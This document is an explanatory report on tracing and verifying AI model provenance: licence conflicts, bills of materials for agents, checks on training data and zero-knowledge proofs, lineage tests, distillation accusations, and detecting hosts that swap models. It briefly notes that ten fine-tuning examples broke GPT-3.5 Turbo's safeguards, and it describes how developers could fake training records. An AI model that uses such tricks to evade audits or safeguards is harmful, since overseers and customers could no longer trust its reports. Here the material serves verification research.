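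Licence terms may be lost most often when a model goes into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, selected 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python projects that use them. They found about 136,000 projects whose code calls one of the models. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568, or 35.5%, had conflicting licences. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, often with restrictions on use, and the project had a permissive one. The rate of conflict between datasets and the models trained on them was 17.5%.

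The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied an earlier study's compatibility rules to the same kind of link, the rate fell to 1.1%, and with the European Commission's rules it was 3.2%. They argue that the older rules miss the terms of AI-specific licences, which commonly require an application to pass on the original terms even if its own code has a different licence. This objection is reasonable, but a project that only downloads a model when it runs and never redistributes it may be free to license its own code under MIT terms. The 35.5% is therefore better evidence of licence terms failing to reach the next user than of a third of these projects breaking the law.

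Many of the conflicts look avoidable. The tool that Jewitt and colleagues built could suggest a compatible licence for 86% of the conflicts between models and projects. But it relies on the licence labels that developers enter, so it would have repeated the Singaporean firm's mistake.

### Compliance Cards

Even with complete records from every supplier, a company has to work out whether its whole product is lawful. In *Compliance Cards*, Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) propose automating that judgement for the EU's AI Act. Each dataset or model supplier fills in a card about its component, and the provider fills in one about the overall project. The cards contain fixed questions with simple answers, such as yes or no. An algorithm made of if-then rules then combines the answers to predict whether the project complies.

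The answers have to be combined because the duties for one part depend on the others. If the project card describes a program that ranks job applicants, the high-risk rules apply, and the algorithm has to check the dataset cards against stricter requirements than for a simple chatbot. The suppliers never need to contact each other, which suits a supply chain that runs through several countries. The potential savings are modest. An EU impact assessment that Marino and colleagues cite put the cost of a documentation review at 3,000 to 7,500 euros for AI systems that serve as safety components.

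Marino and colleagues published templates and working code but did not test the system. They left its accuracy, speed and cost to future work, along with ways to check that the cards are truthful. That last gap is serious because one false answer from a supplier could make a failing project pass. A later paper, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026), treats wrongly declaring a system compliant as the more serious kind of error, since nobody then fixes the problem. It also calls for the information to be current at every moment. For a product updated as often as Composer, a card could be out of date within hours.

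### Bills of materials for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and can use tools, such as a web search or an email account. Its behaviour depends on much more than the model, so several proposals extend the bill of materials. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding the agent's standing instructions, the initial contents of its memory and the outside servers that provide its tools. An entry for a file manager, for instance, would list its version, its hash and the folders it may read or write. This proposal is a concept and has no working tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a similar record in CycloneDX for skills, which are packaged abilities that users can add to an agent. The record includes each skill's permissions and known vulnerabilities.

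In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested tools that generate such bills from an agent's source code. In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. A plain list of parts would include both agents and both tools, but would not show that a request to the first agent can lead the second to send an email.

On 100 projects, the three existing tools compared listed between 141 and 3,615 components each. The one with the longest list recorded no relationships, and the other two recorded 107 and 22. AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships. These counts do not measure accuracy. AgentFlow maps everything the code permits, including paths an agent may never take, and it works only on Python programs built with five common frameworks. It does not cover finished commercial agents, whose source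 code a customer may never see.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic AIBOM" differently, for a bill of materials that software agents keep up to date by watching which components a program loads while it runs. When the researchers switched off the agent that monitors the running program, the bill missed components that loaded late. Their test workloads were statistical analyses in secure research environments, so the results provide little evidence about bills for large language models.

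### Who requires these records

Governments mostly recommend rather than require AI bills of materials. The G7 group describes its elements as "not mandatory", and China, where Moonshot is based, is not a member. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis also reads the text as voluntary, though it expects the records to help companies meet some duties under the AI Act. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad updated their minimum elements for all software, including AI. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, organizations that develop, buy or operate software "should produce and request" such bills. Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), adds that AI systems may need further elements.

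Some binding rules cover software in general. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials when they apply for approval. Starting in December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to produce one that covers at least the main components. Neither law was written with model ancestry in mind, and a manufacturer could probably list a model as one component without naming the model it was built from.

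A stricter law could require a signed statement naming the base model and datasets, but a signed statement can still be false. The buyer could confirm the hashes and perhaps repeat a conversion, but would have to trust the producer about the base model and training data or find independent evidence. Marino and Lane note that researchers still consider it an open problem to verify such information without direct access to the model or data.

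## Can anyone check what a model was trained on?

Methods for checking a developer's account of its training data differ mainly in how much the verifier must trust the developer. A verifier who relies on a published summary must take the developer's word for it. Rerunning part of the training requires much less trust, but the verifier needs the data and code, which a company abroad may refuse to share. Cryptographic proofs are meant to let a verifier check the account without seeing the data, and statistical tests on the finished model can sometimes work without the developer's help.

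### Published summaries

The EU's AI Act requires providers to summarize their training data using a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The provider reports the amount of text as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. It names the large public datasets it used, states whether it licensed other data, and describes its web crawlers and when they ran. It also lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Other fields cover customers' data, AI-generated text, and the steps the provider took to respect copyright opt-outs.

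Such a list doesn't help someone whose website is in the remaining 90% of domains, or an author who wants to know whether a particular book was used. For Kimi K2.5, the size field would read "more than 10 trillion tokens", which is less precise than the figures Moonshot has already published. If Cursor counts as a provider, its summary of the data it added would at least put Sanger's remark about code in an official document.

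Readers can't check a developer's summary of its training data, and regulators may not look closely. Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work. The Office can demand the technical file if it suspects an omission, but the developer also writes that file.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI offered to Californians and released since 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Fine-tuning that materially changes a system counts as a new release, however little computation it took, so the law would cover Composer 2. But the summary concerns data that the developer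 itself used, and Cursor could argue that this excludes Moonshot's. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to the law by describing general categories of data, without listing individual datasets.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's unfair competition law. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went ahead.

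### Rerunning part of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checking a developer's account by repeating selected segments of the training run, because a government that routinely repeated whole runs would need as much computing power as every AI developer combined. The developer hands over the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that supposedly came next, and checks whether the result is close to the following checkpoint.

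To measure how close the two results are, the verifier divides the distance between them by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. Hardware introduces small differences, so a strict limit on this error would fail some honest developers, but a loose limit leaves room to cheat.

Retraining still takes too much compute to check more than a few segments, so a developer could invent most of the checkpoints and hope that the verifier picks the genuine ones. Choi and colleagues found a test that takes less compute and works on every segment. A model briefly overfits to whatever it has just learned from, so it predicts recent training text better than comparable new text, but this advantage gradually fades. In experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small language models, the advantage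 was on average largest at the checkpoint right after the text appeared in training, a peak that invented checkpoints would lack.

The verifier can use the same effect to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. It measures how much the model's advantage on each passage rose during a segment, and does the same for passages that the developer held out of training. It then finds the level that 10% of the held-out passages fall below. If the developer used the declared passages, far fewer than 10% of them should fall below that level. If 3% do, the developer left out at most about 30% of the segment (3 divided by 10).

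A dishonest developer could also work backwards from the finished weights by picking starting weights already close to them or by creating fake data that push the model toward them. To prevent this, the developer has to commit in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data.

These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. Choi and colleagues report that they caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known against proof of learning, an earlier scheme for showing that a company trained its model. But they describe their methods as heuristic, so a new attack might succeed, and they accept that a verifier will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. Changes that small matter, since ten examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The verifier also has to see the data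 and weights and keep them secret, so Moonshot would have to give its most valuable files to a foreign agency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the even harder case in which the two parties are rival states.

### Making a rerun match exactly

Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same training can differ because computers round almost every result, which makes the order of additions matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. Over a whole training run, the small differences can accumulate and lead to different weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) rejects simple comparison as a test because even a correct rerun may not match the original bit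 for bit.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. The team works at Gensyn, a machine-learning company, and its software makes every supported chip add in the same order, round in the same way and draw the same random numbers. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, then published all the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware, such as an Apple computer, and should get exactly the same result, so a cheater can't explain away a mismatch as normal variation between chips.

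The run took 29.5 days on 48 graphics processors. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that it took about five times as long as ordinary optimized training would, but that estimate leaves out the time spent computing hashes. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, their speed figures imply that it took almost seven times as long. To limit the slowdown, they trained with less precise numbers than is usual, which sacrificed some accuracy.

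One machine can't realistically replay all 80,957 training steps, so the plan is for many independent auditors to check a few steps each. Together they must replay nearly every step. A typical step contains about 4.7 million tokens, enough to hide a lot of undeclared text, and if auditors replayed a random 90% of the steps, they would still have a 10% chance of missing a single falsified one. Replaying every step would rule out undeclared data in that run. But few commercial developers would publish all their data to make this possible, and the auditors depend on Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic.

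*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a less demanding system for fine-tuning. The developer commits to intermediate results during training, and protected hardware later recomputes a sample of them. The system adds 11% to 36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it also requires storing 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

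Moonshot could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a claim about its training without showing anyone the data. The company making the claim, called the prover, first publishes a commitment. A commitment fixes the contents of a file, as a hash does, but it also lets the prover later prove facts about parts of the file without revealing the rest.

The prover then has to show that a calculation on the committed numbers was correct. This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a developer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the result is C. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. A verifier can instead pick 1,000 random numbers, multiply B by them, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C multiplied by the same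 random numbers. That takes 3 million multiplications, and if any entry in C is wrong, the two answers will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge proofs use related methods on committed numbers that the verifier never sees.

Anyone with the proof and the commitments can then run the verification, usually within seconds, without trusting the developer or a chipmaker. The prover does most of the computation, because it has to convert the model's arithmetic into a form suited to proofs and account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one graphics processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

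### Proving the training or proving the result

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves every training step. To keep the work manageable, the system covers LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added tables of numbers. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, LoRA at one tested setting trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer commits to the dataset, including each example's source and licence, and publishes the hash of the starting model and the training rules. Each proof shows that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the rules. The system then combines these proofs into one of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to check.

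*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test passages, so it can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves that the committed weights produced the reported score. The proof takes the same amount of computation however long the training lasted.

The "PoT" in the name stands for proof of training, but an auditor can learn little from such a score about which data the developer used. In one example that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text cut a model's average prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could confirm an improvement of that size, but many biomedical collections might have produced it, including one that the developer had no right to use.

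In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to link a model to a particular dataset without proving the training computation itself. In their main example, a hospital signs a description of an approved dataset and a company fine-tunes a model on it. The company proves that the signature is valid, that it subtracted the old weights from the new ones correctly, and that it computed a fingerprint of the difference using random-looking numbers tied to the signed dataset.

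The company would also pass all of these checks if it obtained the signed dataset and then trained on something else, because none of them involves the training itself. Namazi and colleagues' formal definition of a forgery covers only a dataset that the hospital never signed, so it leaves out this case, even though they say that a valid proof implies that the approved data influenced the model.

### What the proofs cost

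Similar proofs for inference show that a committed set of weights produced a particular answer, which would let Cursor's customers check the model behind Composer 2 without receiving the weights. The table includes two such systems, zkLLM and one from the company Attestable, both taken from the survey by Xia and colleagues. The times come from different hardware and input lengths, so they are only roughly comparable.

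| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Every fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA, as measured by Xia and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | 7 billion | 38–253 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion; 13 billion | 41–59 seconds; 131 seconds |
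| ZKPROV (Namazi and colleagues) | A dataset's signature and a change in weights | 8 billion | 1.45 or 122 seconds |
| zkLLM | Processing of a 2,048-token prompt | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Attestable | Inference | 31 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token |

The zkLLMPoT times cover only selected operations. Liang and colleagues timed these separately on artificial numbers, estimated some of the times from other measurements, and added the results, so a complete proof could take longer. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once per model. Both ZKPROV times come from its own paper, which does not explain why they differ.

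At the speeds that Akgül and colleagues report, proving a modest fine-tuning job is feasible. One pass through their set of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps, which would take roughly 15 to 27 hours to prove one after another. VeriLoRA's developers reported that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, but Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times as long when they ran VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion parameters. At the top of that range, 1,000 steps that take 23 seconds in total to run would take almost three days to prove.

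This approach is still far from practical for pretraining. Even if proving took only 5,000 times as long as training, a month of training would take more than 400 years to prove on the same hardware. Proofs of inference are much closer to everyday use, since Attestable's system handles about 53 tokens per second on a single graphics processor. Hardware attestation adds even less overhead, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip.

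A sound method can also fail through a programming error. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for their speed tests, the code did not tie the weight values to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. They also warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and even a correct proof of inference would not reveal this.

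### Testing the finished model

If a developer refuses to cooperate, an outsider can still try a membership test, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. Most of these tests measure how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to do better on text they were trained on. But a model may also predict a text well because the text is full of stock phrases or because other websites quote it.

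In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data. They used Pythia models, whose training data are public. In most cases the tests did barely better than guessing. A model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, among billions of others, so any single text leaves little trace.

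SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* is more optimistic. The research group describes its tests as the first effective ones for pretrained and fine-tuned language models. It recovered more than half of the training set from fine-tuned models. The tests need either the model's weights or its logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token. An outsider can therefore test Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, more thoroughly than Composer 2.

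A court would want to know how often a test flags texts that the developer never used. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles with a method that flags 1% of unused texts. The test would flag about 100 articles even if the developer had used none of them. If it flagged 150, the newspaper could argue that the developer had used about 50, but it couldn't identify which ones.

That argument also depends on the 1% being right. To measure the rate, an expert needs articles that resemble the disputed ones but that the model never saw. If the expert uses articles published after training ended, the test may only be separating old articles from new ones, because the new ones cover different events and use different names. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody can reliably estimate the error rate unless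 they have a comparable model trained without the disputed text. Akgül and colleagues also doubt that such tests can confirm or refute the use of a particular record, which is one reason they want developers to commit to their data before training. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a secret model's score on an article was genuine, but the court would still have to decide whether that score was evidence that the model was trained on the article.

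A publisher can get stronger evidence by planning ahead. It can generate 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random and keep the other 999 private. A model that wasn't trained on the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others. This method can't help with articles already online. For those, the best evidence is long passages that the model reproduces almost word for word, like the 100 examples that The New York Times attached to its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. Such passages are hard to explain unless the model was trained on the text, but they cover only the texts that the model memorized.

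### Lawful sources and undeclared data

Knowing exactly what a model was trained on would not show that the developer obtained the data lawfully. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A pirated e-book can contain the same text as a purchased one, so rerunning the training with either copy would produce the same weights, and a membership test would give the same score. Verifiable Fine-Tuning records a licence for each example, but it proves only that the recorded licence is on an approved list, and the developer supplies the record. A signature from the data's owner, like the hospital's in ZKPROV, would be better evidence of permission.

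It is also hard to show that a developer used nothing beyond what it declared. A published summary can omit a source. Choi and colleagues' checks are likely to miss a few extra examples, while ZKPROV, zkLLMPoT and membership tests don't examine the full list of training data. A complete replay of OPEN-1B would rule out undeclared data for one run that started from random weights. Verifiable Fine-Tuning would do the same for the fine-tuning steps, if its code is correct, but it takes the starting model as given. Even if Cursor had proved every step of its own training in this way, the proof wouldn't cover the roughly 30 trillion tokens used to train its starting model, Kimi K2.5. Only Moonshot could supply evidence about those tokens, and it would have had to start collecting it before the training began.

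## Can a model be identified from its behaviour alone?

An investigator who gets no records from a developer can still send prompts to the model and study its answers. The answers may show whether the model was derived from another, which matters to a licence owner and to anyone tracing a flaw in a base model. They may also show whether a host runs the model it advertises. An intercepted model name revealed Composer 2's base model, so nobody needed such a test, but investigators would have had little other evidence if the developer had been more careful.

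### Testing for descent

Fine-tuning usually changes only part of what a model does, so a fine-tuned model tends to answer like its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The investigator sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model, the supposed parent and several control models that other developers trained independently for similar purposes. The prompts have no obvious continuation, because agreement on a prompt like "To be or not to", which almost any model will complete with "be", would not indicate a shared origin.

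The investigator compares only the first token of each answer. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent, and the investigator needs to compare the suspect with unrelated models as controls. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the supposed parent 620 times and with the closest of ten controls 540 times. If the suspect were no closer to the parent than to that control, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tests. With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, it would occur about once in eight tests, and the investigator would have to send more prompts.

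The suspect must be significantly closer to the parent than to each of the ten controls. Making ten comparisons raises the chance of a fluke, so the test uses stricter limits. The smallest of the ten p-values may be at most 0.5%, the next 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest, which limits the overall risk of a fluke to 5%.

That 5% accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, and badly chosen controls can cause more errors. If the parent and the suspect both write medical reports and the controls are general chatbots, the two will agree unusually often even if neither descends from the other. If one of the controls descends from the parent, the baseline will be too high and the test may miss a real descendant.

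Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. It found 80% to 90% of the true descendants, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct.

### Why it is easier to find the family than the parent

A model can have several ancestors, for example when one company fine-tunes a model and a second company fine-tunes the result. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a procedure that returns a set of likely ancestors. The procedure checks whether the candidate closest to the suspect model is closer than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to the set and repeats the check on the rest, until no remaining candidate passes.

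The evaluation used 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set returned by the method contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included a model that was not an ancestor. But the method's mathematical guarantee only limits how often it misses true ancestors, and a developer facing an accusation cares more about how often it wrongly identifies a model as an ancestor.

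The test's accuracy also depends on how an investigator accesses the model. Chat products wrap each prompt in a template, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reran the test by Nikolić and colleagues with and without these templates. When every model received plain prompts, the test scored a related pair above an unrelated pair 98.8% of the time. When each model received prompts in its recommended format, so that some had templates and others did not, this fell to 55.6%, barely better than chance. An investigator testing a commercial product usually can't remove the template, so the lower figure is probably closer to what such a test would achieve.

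Stemma avoids much of this problem by using multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 questions from a pool of 3,000. On each one, the source model must choose the same wrong option by a clear margin, however the options are ordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that option. Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers, which any good model would give.

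On 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Only 672 of the pairs were unrelated, so the 1% is about seven pairs, too few to estimate the rate precisely. Zhang and colleagues counted any two members of a family as related, including an instruction-tuned model and its parent, so a match doesn't show which model came first.

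*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how hard it is to identify a model's parent. The study gave 32 models 250 prompts and compared the 20 tokens that each model ranked as most likely to come next. It calculated overlap by dividing the number of tokens two lists share by the number of different tokens across both, so two lists with 10 tokens in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The main version of the method needs the weights because it reads the model's internal state just before the output, but a version that uses only the five most likely output tokens separated model families about as well.

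Wu and colleagues then took five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models further on answers from its own model R1. The true base model ranked in the top two candidates every time but first only once. In two cases the top candidate was the instruction-tuned version of the same base, a sibling of the suspect model. Siblings start from the same weights and often go through similar further training, so they can end up closer to each other than to their parent. When the researchers removed the true base from the list, a relative from the same developer came first in all five cases, so a test can produce a plausible but wrong match when the real parent isn't among the candidates.

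Similar training data can also make models alike when they share no weights. Models trained separately on identical data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases and 0.22 for models with no known connection. The two higher averages come from only three pairs each, but models trained on the same data by other organizations showed the same pattern. Models from two companies that trained on much the same web pages could therefore appear to be related.

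For Composer 2, such a test might have pointed to the Kimi family without separating K2 from K2.5, although the two licences require different names on the screen. It might also have found nothing, because Cursor reports using three times as much compute for further training as went into the base model, and Nikolić and colleagues expect heavy further training to hide a model's origin. The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Kimi K2.5. Both Nikolić and colleagues and the Stemma team also assumed that the developer wasn't trying to disguise the model, which may not hold in a licence dispute.

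### What a match proves

Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from a particular base model. A test that finds 85% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 models will produce 85 true matches and 99 false alarms, so only 46% of the flagged models will be descendants. If the match were the only evidence, a court could not find that any one of them was more likely than not to be a descendant.

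This is consistent with the precision of 90% to 95% that Nikolić and colleagues report, because 383 of the 531 models in the larger of their two collections descended from another model, so the test had few chances to raise a false alarm. For 95% of its flags in the regulator's scan to be correct, a test could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 unrelated models. Researchers would need many thousands of unrelated models to measure a rate that low.

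A match from the same test is much more likely to be correct when there is already reason for suspicion. Among 100 models that other evidence gives a 50% chance of being descendants, about 50 are descendants, and the test flags 42 or 43 of them. It also produces an average of half a false match among the other 50, so about 99% of its matches are correct. An intercepted model name would have been a good reason to test Composer 2, and a match would then have been close to conclusive.

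That figure still depends on the 1% rate being right for the model in question. The developer can reply that its model resembles the base because both learned from similar data. Repeating the test wouldn't answer this objection, because the resemblance would remain. An expert witness would have to show how often the test flags independent models trained on similar data, and nobody has measured that on a large scale.

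The researchers are cautious about using their tests as proof. Qiu and colleagues describe provenance tests as a preliminary screening before closer checks, such as examination by experts. Zhang and colleagues write that Stemma's scores should not be "the sole basis for attribution or enforcement decisions". A match from a scan is a good reason to demand training records. An investigator who has both models' files can also compare the weights directly. The German company in the earlier example could do this with the model it bought from Singapore, but Cursor's customers could not with Composer 2.

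### When one model learns from another's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. A company that distils a competitor's model never receives that model's weights, so comparing the two models' weights would not show that one was derived from the other. Similar answers would also be weak evidence, because chatbots' answers circulate widely on the web and a developer can collect them without querying the chatbot.

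The main public accusations of copying rest on evidence about who queried the original model, rather than on how the suspected copy behaves. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of the US company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. For Moonshot, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24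 hours.

These details are specific and would be hard to explain as ordinary use. But they concern the requests, and Anthropic did not report testing the models the three companies later built. The statement also contains no logs that an outsider could examine. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the statement to argue for export controls on chips. It did not say which Kimi models had benefited, so nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether Composer 2 inherited anything from Claude.

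In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a new model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply and reports that several AI experts saw no evidence for the accusation. Two facts weaken Xian's argument. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's release, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training.

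China's Commerce Ministry also pointed to the short interval. It said the accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard, because many US companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry gave no evidence for its accusation against US companies either. The translation is in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

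In September the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the distillation charge to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The same month Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to a Ukrainian news summary (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*). China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic has since concentrated on prevention, and its *Strengthening our defenses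 against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

The two sides disagree about the law as well as the facts. US officials speak of stolen intellectual property, while the experts Shen quotes say that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A breach of Anthropic's terms of use looks easier to prove, but those terms bind whoever opened the account, and Anthropic says the companies often used resellers.

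An auditor whom both companies trusted could answer the factual question by searching Moonshot's training data for the answers in Anthropic's logs. The EU's template for training-data summaries also has a field for AI-generated text, so a provider that concealed such data would make a false statement to a regulator.

### Checking which model a host runs

A host can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one the customer paid for. A customer who pays Microsoft for Kimi K2.5, which Fireworks AI runs, sees only the text and has no direct way to check which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to detect such a substitution.

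The simplest way to identify a model from its behaviour is to ask it what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions to several models 500 times each. The models could name their family or developer, but they gave their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. The answer also depends on the host's instructions to the model, so it is weak evidence of the model's identity.

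A second method trains a program to recognize a model's style. In earlier research, this method distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models in one series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tried to use it to distinguish full-precision models from quantized copies, with 10,000 training samples per model version, but accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

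In equality testing, the auditor sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how often the answers have the same token in the same position. If the host's answers match each other more closely than they match the trusted copy's, the two sets probably come from different models. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and measures again. When Cai and colleagues ran the test with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, it detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

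Log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token was, are better evidence of its identity, but not every host reveals them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock gave none.

### Honest hosts that look dishonest

Equality testing assumes that an honest host runs the model exactly as the auditor does, but hosts often don't. They choose the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They may also discourage repetition or add a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Each of these choices changes the text the model produces, and hosts often leave them undocumented.

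*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) describes a test that allows for such differences. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, collects one answer to each, and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. An answer is surprising if it contains tokens that the model would rarely choose at that point. The auditor then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. This adjustment removes much of the effect of an honest host's settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, but individual answers from a substitute model still look surprising.

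Finally, the auditor counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations above what the model would normally produce. In theory, 200 answers from a plainly configured model should contain fewer than one on average. Honest hosts can produce several, so Mei and colleagues simulated 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and raised an alarm only when the count exceeded a threshold of 5 to 8, depending on the model and answer length. An audit costs less than 16 cents in host charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

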